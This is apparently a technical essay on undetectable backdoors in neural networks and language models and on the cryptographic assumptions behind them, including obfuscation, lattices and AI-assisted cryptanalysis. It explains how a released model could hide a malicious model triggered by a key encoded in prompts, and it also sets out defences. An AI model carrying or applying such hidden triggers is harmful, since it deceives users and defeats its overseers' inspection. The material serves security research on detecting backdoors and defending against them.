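The released model contains an honest language model and a malicious one. It decodes each prompt, applies G to the result, and switches to the malicious model if the output equals the stored value t. A student might use such a backdoor to make a university's AI assistant alter academic records. Theorem 4.9 of the paper states that, given iO, one-way functions and a steganographic function, this release is white-box undetectable and behaves like the malicious model on any prompt in which the attacker has encoded the seed. The proof of undetectability is the same as before. An honest developer would need more padding here, because its circuit would have to match the combined size of two language models, unless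 the two could share most of their gates.

A 128-bit key requires 2^128 variations of each prompt. If every variation is a choice between two spellings, the prompt needs at least 128 words that can be misspelled. About half the bits of a random key are 1s, so around 64 of those words would contain a mistake. Less conspicuous codes are possible:

- With four interchangeable phrasings at each point, the prompt needs 64 such points.
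- With sixteen phrasings at each point, it needs 32.
- In a 1,000-word prompt, there are about 2^132 ways to choose 19 words to misspell, so 19 mistakes are enough.

A one-line question offers far fewer than 2^128 natural variations. The definition requires the encoder to work on every prompt, but it doesn't require the altered prompt to resemble the original. An encoder that deleted the prompt and wrote out the key in 0s and 1s would satisfy it. Theorem 4.9 therefore doesn't guarantee that the trigger is inconspicuous. The theorem for ordinary networks does limit how far each number in the input moves.

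The theorem also covers only one step of text generation. A language model adds one token at a time and takes the extended text as its next input, so to control a whole answer, the backdoor has to recover the same key after every new token. A decoder that ignored the tokens the model added could do this, but the definition doesn't require decoders to ignore them.

Kalavasis and colleagues drop the signature from their construction for language models and don't prove that this backdoor is non-replicable. In a loan application, the signature covers the high-order digits and is stored in the low-order ones. A prompt has no such division, so hiding a signature in it changes the text that the signature is supposed to cover. Signing a spell-corrected version of the prompt might avoid this, but the prompt would then need room for both the signature and the key. Kalavasis and colleagues leave this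 problem to future work. Without a signature, someone who obtained one triggered prompt and knew the code could hide the same key in any other prompt.

### Would honest firms release such models?

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that even the honest models in this theorem must contain obfuscated circuits. They consider these models more contrived than the honest models in their own construction, which does not use iO. They also describe the obfuscation-based constructions as inefficient and far from practical.

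Their objection limits what the theorem implies for current models. A network made of 129 shifted copies of an obfuscated circuit looks nothing like a network produced by ordinary training. A bank that received one would see immediately that its supplier had obfuscated the model, which would be suspicious unless other suppliers did the same. So the theorem is best read as a warning that if firms start to obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets, their customers will lose the ability to check for backdoors by inspection.

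### Disabling triggers without finding the backdoor

A defender who cannot detect the backdoor may still be able to disable it. Kalavasis and colleagues concede that adding random noise to the input would disturb the low-order digits, and that a second language model could correct the spelling in a prompt. Both defences are consistent with the theorem, which only concerns telling models apart.

Rounding works even better than noise. If the bank keeps only the first 10 binary digits of each field, it erases the seed and the signature completely. The Lipschitz condition also limits how much rounding changes honest applicants' scores. With L = 10, the change is at most 10/1,024, or about 0.01, so rounding can affect only decisions close to the cutoff.

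The bank can also detect triggers at runtime by changing the last digit of one field and running the model again. If the application was a trigger, this corrupts the seed or the signature, and the model returns to its honest answer. An ordinary application's score would barely change, so the bank rejects any application whose score jumps. This works because the backdoored model accurately copies the honest one everywhere except at the triggers, and the honest model gives similar scores to neighbouring inputs. The same check fails against the attack by Christiano and colleagues, because a pseudorandom function's values at neighbouring inputs give no information about its value at the trigger.

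| | Backdoor in a trained model | Backdoor in a pseudorandom function |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | iO and one-way functions | iO and one-way functions |
| Original function | any suitable trained network, after obfuscation | an obfuscated pseudorandom function |
| Triggers | one close to every input | a single random input |
| Static detection | infeasible | infeasible |
| Runtime detection | easy: change a digit and run the model again | infeasible |

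Kalavasis and colleagues reply that modified attacks could get past such defences, as has often happened in the history of cryptographic backdoors, but they don't construct one. An attacker could, for instance, use an error-correcting code to spread the key over more digits, so that it survived a few changes. The key still wouldn't survive rounding unless the attacker moved part of it into the high-order digits, where the changes to the file would be larger and easier to notice.

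The strength of this reply depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves last. Christiano and colleagues argue that runtime detection is enough when the attacker can modify the model only once, because the defender can then respond after delivery. If a bank decides to round its inputs after it receives the model, it defeats a consultancy that relied on the low-order digits, but a consultancy that knows the rounding rule in advance can design its triggers around it. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker know the defender's strategy in advance in their game, but no comparable theorem covers a model whose scores vary smoothly from one application to the next.

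## Is obfuscation needed, or do weaker assumptions suffice?

The attacks by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Christiano and colleagues both assume that indistinguishability obfuscators exist. Much of the threat would remain even if none existed, because some undetectable backdoors need only one-way functions and others need only the hardness of lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some fixed vectors, and a typical hard problem is to find a short non-zero vector in it.

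### Signatures alone

One-way functions are enough to put a backdoor in any classifier if the defender has only black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check that runs alongside the original classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the two classifiers differ, even if it can read the altered classifier's code.

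But a white-box defender can see the check and reject the model. The check is small enough to overlook easily in a large network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network of depth four can verify some lattice-based signatures, so adding the check to a deeper network doesn't increase that network's depth.

Further training may not remove the check either. Goldwasser and colleagues convert any network into one that computes the same function, has one extra layer, and does not change under gradient descent. The new network corrects for a change to any single weight, so the gradient is zero for every loss function.

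Goldwasser and colleagues considered hiding the check with obfuscation but wrote that iO's guarantee was too weak. It is too weak on its own, because the altered classifier and the original compute different functions. Kalavasis and colleagues later solved this by adding a test against the output of a pseudorandom generator.

### Tampering with the random numbers

An attacker can also avoid adding any code. Many training methods start from random numbers, and a dishonest contractor can choose those numbers so that they contain a backdoor but still look random. Goldwasser and colleagues do this for random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. On an input x, the network outputs the sign of

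w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)).

The vectors g₁, …, g_m have normally distributed entries, and the numbers b₁, …, b_m are random. Training sets only the weights w₁, …, w_m.

The dishonest contractor draws each g so that its inner product with a secret vector s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81, and cos(2π × 0.6) is about −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the network's decision reverses.

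Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. If that is infeasible, no efficient defender can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. If the bank demanded a proof that the contractor ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the contractor could supply one, because it tampered only with the random number generator.

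For inputs with d entries, s can have as few as d^c non-zero entries for any fixed c > 0. With 10,000 entries and c = 1/4, that is about ten. But the backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s.

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a backdoor for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting whether random data varies unusually much along a hidden direction with few non-zero entries. The attacker builds such a direction into the random weights. Adding that direction to an input increases the variance of the numbers that reach the ReLU units, which raises the network's output.

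An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily useful. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, for the Fourier-feature backdoor, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead the network) than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that changes made with the key, of size about d^c, were far smaller than the √d typical of natural adversarial examples. But √d is only an upper limit on the usual distance from an input to the decision boundary, and a particular network's boundary can be much closer.

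This also weakens one consequence that Goldwasser and colleagues draw. They argue that if a training method produced perfectly robust networks, an undetectable backdoor for it would rule out any efficient test that certifies robustness, because the test would separate honest networks from backdoored ones. The argument is sound, but training with random Fourier features does not appear to produce such networks. If outsiders can find strong adversarial examples in the backdoored networks, they must be able to find them in the honest ones too, because otherwise their success would reveal the backdoor.

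### A frozen first layer in a deep network

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea of tampering with random numbers to deep networks. They also obtain a guarantee against defenders with unlimited time. Their theorem covers networks that meet these conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by an m × n matrix A, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are independent and normally distributed, and training never changes them.
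- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they keep nearby points close together and distant points apart, within fixed factors. This rules out ordinary ReLU units and any later layer that compresses its input.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel intensities from 0 to 255.

The backdoor key is a vector z whose entries are each 1 or −1. For any input x, the network gives x and x + z almost the same output, even though adding z changes the input a lot. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. The backdoor could cause a false match in a system that compares images by their outputs. It would be of little use to the consultancy in the loan example, because a refused applicant's altered file would still get almost the same score.

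To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks z at random and draws each row of A so that its inner product with z is almost zero. Suppose z = (1, −1, −1, 1) and an ordinary random row is (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8). Their inner product is 2.2. Subtracting 0.545z from the row gives (−0.045, −0.655, 0.845, 0.255), whose inner product with z is 0.02. Each entry moves less in longer rows, typically by about 1/√n for n inputs, or 0.01 when n is 10,000. Since Az is then almost zero, A(x + z) is almost equal to Ax, and the later layers keep the outputs close.

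A defender with unlimited time could find a z that works by trying all 2^n candidates, but this wouldn't prove that the matrix has a backdoor, because honest matrices have such vectors too. In an honest matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns, a typical row's inner product with a vector of 1s and −1s is around 10 in absolute value. Of the 2^100 such vectors, on average about 136 bring all ten inner products within 0.02 of zero. The attacker's advantage is knowing a vector that works. Anyone else would have to find one from the matrix alone, which Bogdanov and colleagues show is infeasible under standard lattice assumptions when n and m are large.

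This argument requires the later layers to be bi-Lipschitz. If an outsider then found two inputs with almost equal outputs, their first-layer outputs would also be almost equal, so the difference between the inputs would solve the lattice problem. A later layer that compressed its input could create collisions that are easier to find.

The theorem states that no defender, however powerful, can distinguish an honest network from a backdoored one with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound shrinks as n/m grows, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that almost reaches it, in which the defender sums the squares of all the entries in A. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sum for an honest matrix is about 1,000,000. Forcing 100 inner products to be almost zero lowers the average by about 100,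 while the sum normally varies by about 1,400. The test is therefore correct about 51.4% of the time. Reducing its advantage to 2^-40 would require n to be about 2^76 times as large as m.

Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as how many times closer together the key's owner can bring two outputs than outsiders can. Apart from constants and small factors, the theorem guarantees a strength of 2^(n/m)/√(nm), divided by a factor for the distortion in the later layers. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the strength before that division is about 10^27. Each layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant, can reduce it a hundredfold when the constant is 0.01, the usual setting. Five such layers would leave about 10^17.

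The theorem guarantees little about the networks in their experiments. They trained a network to represent small pictures of clothing, and its first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A linear classifier on the full network's output reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The conditions therefore still allow useful learning, but because n/m is only about 3, the guaranteed strength is below 1.

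In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, Bogdanov and colleagues planted backdoors about 10^9 times stronger than anything their search algorithms could find. A 10-row matrix with no planted backdoor has less than a 10^-60 chance of containing a backdoor vector this strong, so a defender with unlimited time could expose the planted one by searching for it. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover backdoors this strong, but think efficient defenders may still be unable to detect them.

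### A punctured key that hides its own hole

These results all concern static detection. For runtime detection, the question is whether Christiano and colleagues' attack can work without an obfuscator. The attack uses obfuscation to hide which point is missing from its punctured key, but a private puncturable pseudorandom function (PRF) has punctured keys that hide this without obfuscation. ARC remarks in a footnote that such a PRF "might also suffice", but gives no proof. The argument below is only a sketch based on the definitions.

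The attacker uses uniformly random n-bit inputs and plays as follows:

1. The attacker picks a PRF key k and a random point u. It commits to f, the circuit that evaluates one bit of the PRF with k punctured at u.
2. A random draw produces the trigger x∗.
3. The attacker punctures k at x∗ instead. The backdoored function f∗ is the same circuit with this new key.

A punctured key still returns a value at its missing point, but that value may differ from the PRF's true value. So f and f∗ can differ only at u and x∗, which make up at most a 2/2^n fraction of inputs. At x∗, f returns the PRF's true bit. That bit looks random to anyone who holds the key punctured at x∗, so f∗ returns the opposite bit about half the time.

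Write k_u for the key punctured at u, and k_0 for the key punctured at the string of zeros. The defender sees either k_u with a random input x, or k_x∗ with the trigger. The first and last steps of the chain

(k_u, x) ≈ (k_0, x) ≡ (k_0, x∗) ≈ (k_x∗, x∗)

follow from privacy, which makes a key punctured at any chosen point indistinguishable from one punctured at zero. The middle step holds because x and x∗ are both random and independent of k_0. Dropping the inputs from the chain also rules out static detection.

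The defender must therefore accept about equally often in both cases. Call this probability a. When the defender holds f, it wins with probability a. When it holds f∗, it loses only if it accepts and the backdoor is valid, meaning that the bit at x∗ really did flip. The defender cannot predict whether the bit flipped, so it accepts a valid backdoor with probability about a/2. Its overall chance of winning is

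½a + ½(1 − a/2) = 1/2 + a/4.

The defender's best strategy is to accept every time, which wins about three quarters of rounds. These are all the honest rounds, plus the half of the other rounds in which the attacker failed to make a valid backdoor. An efficiently defendable class must allow any desired confidence, including 99%, so a cap of about 75% shows that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable.

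### Building the key from lattices

The sketch is only useful if private puncturable PRFs exist. *Private Puncturable PRFs From Standard Lattice Assumptions* (Boneh, Kim and Montgomery, 2017) gave the first construction from standard lattice problems, one of which is learning with errors (LWE). LWE multiplies a secret vector s by a public random matrix modulo q and adds a little noise to each result. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the noisy results from random numbers.

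In their PRF, the secret key is such a vector s. The public matrices determine a number modulo q for each input, and the PRF's value is that number rounded to one of p levels. The punctured key contains an encryption of the missing point x∗ under a fully homomorphic scheme, which allows computation on encrypted data. To evaluate the PRF at x, the holder of the key tests under encryption whether x equals x∗. The encrypted answer feeds into the rest of the calculation:

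- If x differs from x∗, the result is the correct number plus a little noise, which rounding usually removes.
- If x equals x∗, the result is also shifted by the inner product of s with a public random vector. With its noise, this shift is itself an LWE sample, so the true value looks random to the holder.

Rounding can fail near a boundary. Suppose q = 1,000, p = 10, and the noise is 3. If the true number is 437, the noisy one is 440, and both round to level 4. But if the true number is 449, which also rounds to level 4, the noisy one is 452, which rounds to level 5. Boneh and colleagues therefore prove a weaker form of correctness, in which no efficient algorithm can find an input other than x∗ where the punctured key gives the wrong value. Their proof uses a second lattice assumption, the hardness of the one-dimensional short integer solution problem.

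Weaker correctness is enough for the sketch. It rules out a punctured key that is wrong on more than a negligible fraction of inputs, because an efficient algorithm could then find an error by picking inputs at random. So f and f∗ may differ at points other than u and x∗, but only on a negligible fraction of inputs, which is below any inverse polynomial limit on ε once n is large.

Their security proofs are also selective, so the adversary must name the missing point before it sees anything that depends on the key. Selective security is enough for the backdoor game, as it is with ordinary punctured keys, because the trigger is random. Yang removes this restriction in *Privately Puncturing PRFs from Lattices* with only a polynomial loss in security.

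The last difference is that the output is a number from 0 to p − 1 instead of a bit. If p is even, the attacker's circuit can return 1 when this number is below p/2 and 0 otherwise. The definitions therefore fit the sketch, but the parameters that Boneh and colleagues choose require a fairly strong lattice assumption. The underlying problems must stay hard even when a solver only has to come within a sub-exponential factor of the best answer.

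One-way functions alone would suffice for a similar attack if the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f. They are enough to build a distributed point function, a pair of keys whose functions differ at exactly one input, though neither key reveals which. An attacker could release one key as f and the other as f∗. But Boneh and colleagues point out that the special input must be known before either key is made. In a private puncturable PRF, the master key comes first and the missing point can come later, as the backdoor game requires.

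### From three quarters to one half

The cap of three quarters comes only from the attacker's failures. A programmable PRF would prevent them by letting the attacker choose the value that the punctured key returns at the punctured point. The attacker would compute the true bit b at x∗ and program the key to return 1 − b. The original function f would use a key programmed with a random bit at the random point u. Since b looks random to the holder of the key, so does 1 − b. So if a key programmed with a random bit hides the programmed point, a key programmed with 1 − b does too. Every backdoor would be valid, and an efficient defender's chance of winning would fall to almost exactly one half. This step is also a derivation from the definitions.

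Private puncturing can achieve nearly the same result if the attacker combines several PRFs. Let f return the exclusive-or of t independent PRFs, each with a key punctured at its own random point. After seeing x∗, the attacker goes through the PRFs in order, puncturing each one at x∗ instead, and stops when a PRF's bit at x∗ flips, since that also flips f(x∗).

The defender can't tell how many keys the attacker changed, because each key hides its missing point and whether its bit flipped. The attack fails only if none of the t bits flips, which happens with probability about 2^-t. With ten PRFs, it fails about once in 1,024 rounds, and an efficient defender wins at most about 50.05% of the time. With n PRFs, an efficient defender's advantage over guessing is negligible, and f and f∗ differ on at most n + 1 inputs, apart from any rounding errors.

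If these sketches are right, lattice assumptions imply that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, just as iO and one-way functions do. A proof that iO is impossible would not by itself show that these circuits are efficiently defendable.

### What obfuscation still adds

The lattice attacks work only on functions built for the purpose. A private puncturable PRF hides a change at one point of a pseudorandom function, but gives no way to hide a change to a loan model. The static backdoors apply to useful models, but only those with a suitable random layer, and they give the attacker a limited kind of control. The Fourier-feature key reverses a decision, and the key of Bogdanov and colleagues makes two outputs nearly equal. The attacker uses either key by adding it to the input as a vector, so anyone who sees a key used once can copy it.

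With iO, the attacker can hide any alternative behaviour in any program, as long as a secret test controls when that behaviour runs. Kalavasis and colleagues use iO to put a backdoor in any suitable trained network, with a separate signature for each customer. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both undetectable to a white-box defender and impossible to copy. The Kalavasis construction has both properties, but only if honest firms also obfuscate their models.

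Some stronger versions of private puncturing imply iO. A private constrained PRF has keys that each work on a chosen set of inputs and hide what that set is. Yang notes that, for certain kinds of set, such a PRF implies iO if the sets stay hidden from someone who holds several keys. The backdoor game does not need this multi-key security because the defender receives only one of f and f∗.

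## How far can the assumption that obfuscation exists be trusted?

Nobody has proved that indistinguishability obfuscators exist. Cryptographers build a candidate and prove that anyone who could break it could also solve some other problem. The candidate therefore deserves about as much trust as the claim that the other problem is hard. The first candidates had no such proof based on a problem that anyone had studied independently.

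Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate obfuscator in 2013. It used multilinear maps, which encode numbers so that anyone can add and multiply the hidden values a limited number of times and check whether the result is zero. The maps are supposed to reveal nothing else. The known maps hid each number under noise, and a successful zero check leaked an equation about that noise. Attackers combined these equations to recover hidden values. Designers repaired the maps or changed how their obfuscators used them, and further attacks followed. Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, judge that the security of the multilinear-map approach is still not well understood.

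### Four assumptions

In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai proved that iO follows from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. The assumptions concern learning with errors (LWE), learning parity with noise (LPN), very simple pseudorandom generators, and pairings. The journal version of their paper is *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*.

Hsieh and colleagues explain that, given LWE, obfuscating all polynomial-size circuits reduces to a problem that looks much easier. The obfuscator only has to handle circuits with so few inputs that it can write out the whole table of values, and the obfuscated circuit only has to be substantially shorter than that table. For example, a circuit with 20 input bits has a table of 2^20 bits, about a million. An obfuscated circuit of 2^18 bits, about 262,000, would be short enough if the same rate of compression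 held for larger tables.

Even the easier problem is hard because it requires randomness. The obfuscated circuit has to release each table entry under fresh random masking so that it reveals nothing else, and storing a million masks would take more space than the table. The obfuscator therefore hides a short seed in the program, and the user's computer expands the seed into masks without revealing it. The other three assumptions make this possible.

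**A local pseudorandom generator** computes each output bit from a constant number of seed bits. In a well-known candidate, each output bit is

x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ (x₄ AND x₅),

where ⊕ is exclusive-or and the five x's are seed bits, chosen at random and publicly for each output. The assumption is that some local generator stretches n bits to n^(1+τ) bits for a constant τ > 0. With n = 10,000 and τ = 1/4, it turns 10,000 bits into 100,000.

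**Pairings** allow a little arithmetic on hidden numbers. In a suitable group with generator g, one can publish g^a without giving away a. Multiplying g^a by g^b gives g^(a+b), so anyone can add hidden numbers. A pairing e also lets anyone multiply two of them, because

e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab).

The result lies in a different group, where no second multiplication is possible. If the final hidden number is 0 or 1, anyone can read it by comparing the result with the two possible group elements.

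The theorem uses the decision linear assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm given g, g^a, g^b, g^(ac) and g^(bd) can distinguish g^(c+d) from a random group element. A simpler assumption, that g^(ab) looks random to someone who has g^a and g^b, is false when both inputs of the pairing e come from the same group, because anyone can test whether an element h equals g^(ab) by checking whether e(g, h) = e(g^a, g^b).

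One multiplication is not enough to compute the local generator, because x ⊕ y in ordinary arithmetic is x + y − 2xy, which makes each output bit of the example a polynomial of degree five.

**Learning parity with noise** (LPN) closes this gap. The problem is to solve linear equations in ℓ unknowns modulo a large prime when a random fraction 1/ℓ^δ of the equations are off by a random amount, for a constant δ between 0 and 1. The rest are exactly right, whereas in LWE every equation is slightly wrong. With ℓ = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, one equation in 100 is wrong. A solver could pick 10,000 equations at random, but the probability that all of them are right is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^-44.

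Jain, Lin and Sahai add one LPN value to each seed bit and publish the sums. The sums are public, so the calculation can multiply them as often as necessary, and only the ℓ unknowns have to stay hidden. The seed is far longer than the list of unknowns, which leaves room to store all products of up to three of them. A single multiplication then gives any product of five:

s₁s₂s₃s₄s₅ = (s₁s₂s₃)(s₄s₅).

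The few wrong equations spoil a few output bits. The obfuscator includes compressed corrections for these bits, and recovering the corrections also takes only one multiplication.

The LWE assumption in the theorem is fairly strong because it lets the modulus be up to 2^(k^ε) times as large as the noise, where k is the number of unknowns and ε is some constant between 0 and 1. When k is 1,024 and ε is 1/2, this ratio is 2^32. A higher ratio makes the problem easier, since the noise matters less. Once the ratio is exponential in k, a standard lattice algorithm solves LWE in polynomial time.

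### What "sub-exponential" demands

Ordinary hardness means that polynomial-time algorithms have a negligible advantage. The theorem requires all four problems to be sub-exponentially hard, which means that for each one there is a constant c > 0 such that even algorithms that run for 2^(λ^c) steps have an advantage below 2^-(λ^c).

The proof needs the extra strength because its hybrid argument is very long. To show that the obfuscations of two equivalent circuits look alike, the proof switches from one circuit to the other, one input at a time, which takes about 2^n steps for n-bit inputs. If n = 256 and c = 1/2, a security parameter of 512² = 262,144 bounds the advantage at each step by 2^-512, so the total is bounded by about 2^-256. Under ordinary hardness, a sum of 2^256 negligible quantities might be large. Jain, Lin and Sahai show that ordinary hardness of the same four problems still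 gives functional encryption, in which the holder of a key for a function f can learn f(x) from an encryption of x but nothing more about x.

Sub-exponential hardness is compatible with attacks much faster than exhaustive search. For example, in the local generator with 10,000 seed bits and 100,000 outputs, guessing one of the two bits in an output's AND turns that output into a linear equation in the other bits. Guessing 500 seed bits gives about 9,750 linear equations in the remaining 9,500, which linear algebra can solve. The attacker tries at most 2^500 guesses instead of 2^10,000. In general the exponent is around n^(1−τ), so the attack rules out only large values of c.

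In 2022 Jain, Lin and Sahai shortened the list by removing LWE, which leaves LPN, local generators and pairings. According to Hsieh and colleagues, a further construction can replace the local generator with sparse LPN, where each equation involves only a few unknowns. An obfuscator's security therefore doesn't have to depend on lattices, but all of these constructions use pairings.

### Why a quantum computer would break the pairing part

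Shor's algorithm, which needs a large quantum computer, efficiently recovers a from g^a. Solving the decision linear problem then takes two divisions and an addition. Suppose the group has 101 elements, and the algorithm finds the exponents 7, 10, 35 and 30 for g^a, g^b, g^(ac) and g^(bd). Then c = 35/7 = 5 and d = 30/10 = 3, so the last element should have exponent 8 if it is g^(c+d). A random element would have that exponent with probability 1/101.

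LPN and local generators have no known efficient quantum attack, but the proof also needs secure pairings, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Such computers are still "a technology of the future" (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). In the loan example, a bank that kept its copy of the model could examine it again once such a computer existed, but by then the consultancy could have been selling approvals for years.

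### LWE with published hints

Many researchers trying to build an obfuscator that resists quantum attacks have turned to homomorphic encryption based on LWE. The obfuscator publishes an encryption of the circuit, from which anyone can compute an encryption of the circuit's whole table of outputs. It also publishes a short hint that decrypts the table. Proving the obfuscator secure then requires assuming that LWE remains hard for someone who has the hint.

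The hint is dangerous because decryption can expose noise. Suppose an encrypted 1 decrypts to 500,000 plus some noise, and an encrypted 0 decrypts to the noise alone. Computing on encrypted data changes the noise by an amount that depends on the circuit. If the noise at some table entry is 13 for the formula a(b + c) and 7 for ab + ac, anyone who sees the exact result can tell the formulas apart. Adding a random whole number between −10,000 and 10,000 would almost hide the difference, because a shift of 6 would then give an observer an advantage of only about 0.03%. A real proof would use a far wider range. But every table entry needs its own random number, and all of these numbers have to be generated from something much shorter than the table.

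Five papers published in 2020 and 2021 proposed schemes of this kind, and attacks soon followed. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) broke the assumption that Devadas and colleagues had proposed the year before, even though it was simple to state and its designers had tested it thoroughly. The attack solves a single, carefully designed system of linear equations in polynomial time. If a plausible conjecture holds, the attack also rules out every variant of the assumption strong enough for iO.

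Hsieh and colleagues compare four broken assumptions. A counterexample here is one way of filling in an assumption's details that makes it false. This is a weaker result than an attack on every version of the assumption.

| Assumption | Where the weakness lay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness | a hint that revealed encryption randomness | counterexample |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | leaked noise | counterexample |
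| Subspace flooding (Devadas and colleagues) | a hint that revealed an LWE secret | attack |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | leaked noise | counterexample |

The last one supported a weaker kind of obfuscation, for circuits whose outputs look random. Apart from contrived counterexamples, the successful attacks all used the hint or the leaked noise and did not use the LWE samples themselves.

Hsieh and colleagues designed their own assumption, circular security with random opening, to remove both weaknesses. In their scheme, anyone can calculate certain encryptions of zero from the published data. The hint is an "opening" of these encryptions, meaning random numbers that would have produced them. The obfuscator picks it at random from all the openings that fit, so taken alone, the hint is random noise. It also satisfies its equation exactly, whereas several earlier hints satisfied theirs only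 approximately, and the size of the error revealed information about the hidden noise. Multiplying the public key by the new hint only gives back encryptions that the attacker could already calculate.

An attacker would therefore have to combine the hint and the samples in some less obvious way, and Hsieh, Jain and Lin know of no existing technique that does this. Jain and Lin had helped to break subspace flooding, so they knew the earlier attacks well. Still, the lack of a known technique mainly shows that the earlier attacks don't work here.

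*Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) presented a second proposal at the same conference. Its hints are drawn from a public bell-shaped distribution, subject only to the condition that decryption gives the right answer. To produce them efficiently, Cini, Lai and Woo generate matrices with a trapdoor that lets its owner change which secret a set of LWE samples appears to contain. The trapdoor's security follows from the NTRU assumption that the ratio of two polynomials with small coefficients looks random modulo q. The obfuscator also needs a new assumption, equivocal LWE, for which they give some evidence and suggest targets for attack.

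Both proposals are much younger than LWE, which dates from 2005, and far fewer people have tried to break them. Their predecessors' record is a good reason to trust them less than the 2021 assumptions, at least where quantum attacks are not a concern.

### Obfuscating pseudorandom functions is enough

In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) define average-case iO, a form of iO for pseudorandom functions (PRFs). They show that average-case iO, together with LWE, is enough to give iO for all polynomial-size circuits if both are sub-exponentially secure. The result also holds against quantum attackers if both assumptions do.

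The attack by Christiano and colleagues on runtime defenders also obfuscates a PRF. Assuming that only PRFs can be obfuscated is not much weaker than assuming general iO, because given LWE, an obfuscator that handles PRFs in Branco and colleagues' sense can be turned into one that handles every circuit. But PRFs do give researchers a narrower target, since a convincing way to obfuscate them would, together with LWE, supply everything their theorem assumes.

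Branco and colleagues also construct an obfuscator for circuits with small tables from LWE alone, but in the pseudorandom oracle model, an idealised setting. Its security is heuristic for one specific PRF, and they prove it only against classical attackers.

### What AI cryptanalysis has changed

For most of iO's history, researchers trusted an assumption because experts had tried and failed to break it. AI models can now do some of this work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks, both found by Claude Mythos Preview.

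The first was on HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of review as a candidate for a US standard. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice. This reduced the work needed to recover the smallest version's key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, but users would need keys twice as long. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

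The second was on AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, weakened from 10 rounds to 7. The model made the best attack on this version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack remains impractical because it requires the encryptions of 2^105 messages that the attacker chooses.

Neither result affects the assumptions behind iO. HAWK relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden match between two lattices, a different problem from LWE, and Anthropic says the attack does not apply to lattice cryptography in general. No theorem about iO depends on AES.

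The attack on HAWK suggests that newer assumptions are the most exposed. HAWK dates from 2022, and Saarinen notes that its designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack. The hint assumptions are newer still, so a model that can combine known techniques quickly has a better chance against them than against LWE. An attack on random opening would also be fairly easy to confirm. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check an attack that runs to completion, whereas experts may take much longer to check a theoretical speed-up. Hsieh and colleagues specify their assumption fully, so a tester could generate samples and see whether the attack distinguishes them.

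**Lattices.** On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, one of which contains a new quantum attack. The attack applies to structured lattices, where a few numbers determine a whole matrix. For example, the row (3, 1, 4, 1) can generate the next row, (−1, 3, 1, 4), by moving every entry one place to the right and changing the sign of the one that wraps around. This structure saves space but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

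A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reviewed the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as

n^(poly(k) log n),

where n is the size of each structured block and k, the rank, is the number of blocks. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, first wrote that the structured forms of LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. As Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, records, Aaronson later stressed that the time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend on whether someone can improve this.

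The attack is useless at present against deployed encryption, because it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest standard parameters. But an impractical quasi-polynomial attack is still enough to disqualify an assumption that a problem is sub-exponentially hard, because for every c > 0 its running time falls below 2^(n^c) once n is large enough. For example, with n = 2^20 and constants ignored, n^(log n) is 2^400, while 2^√n is 2^1024.

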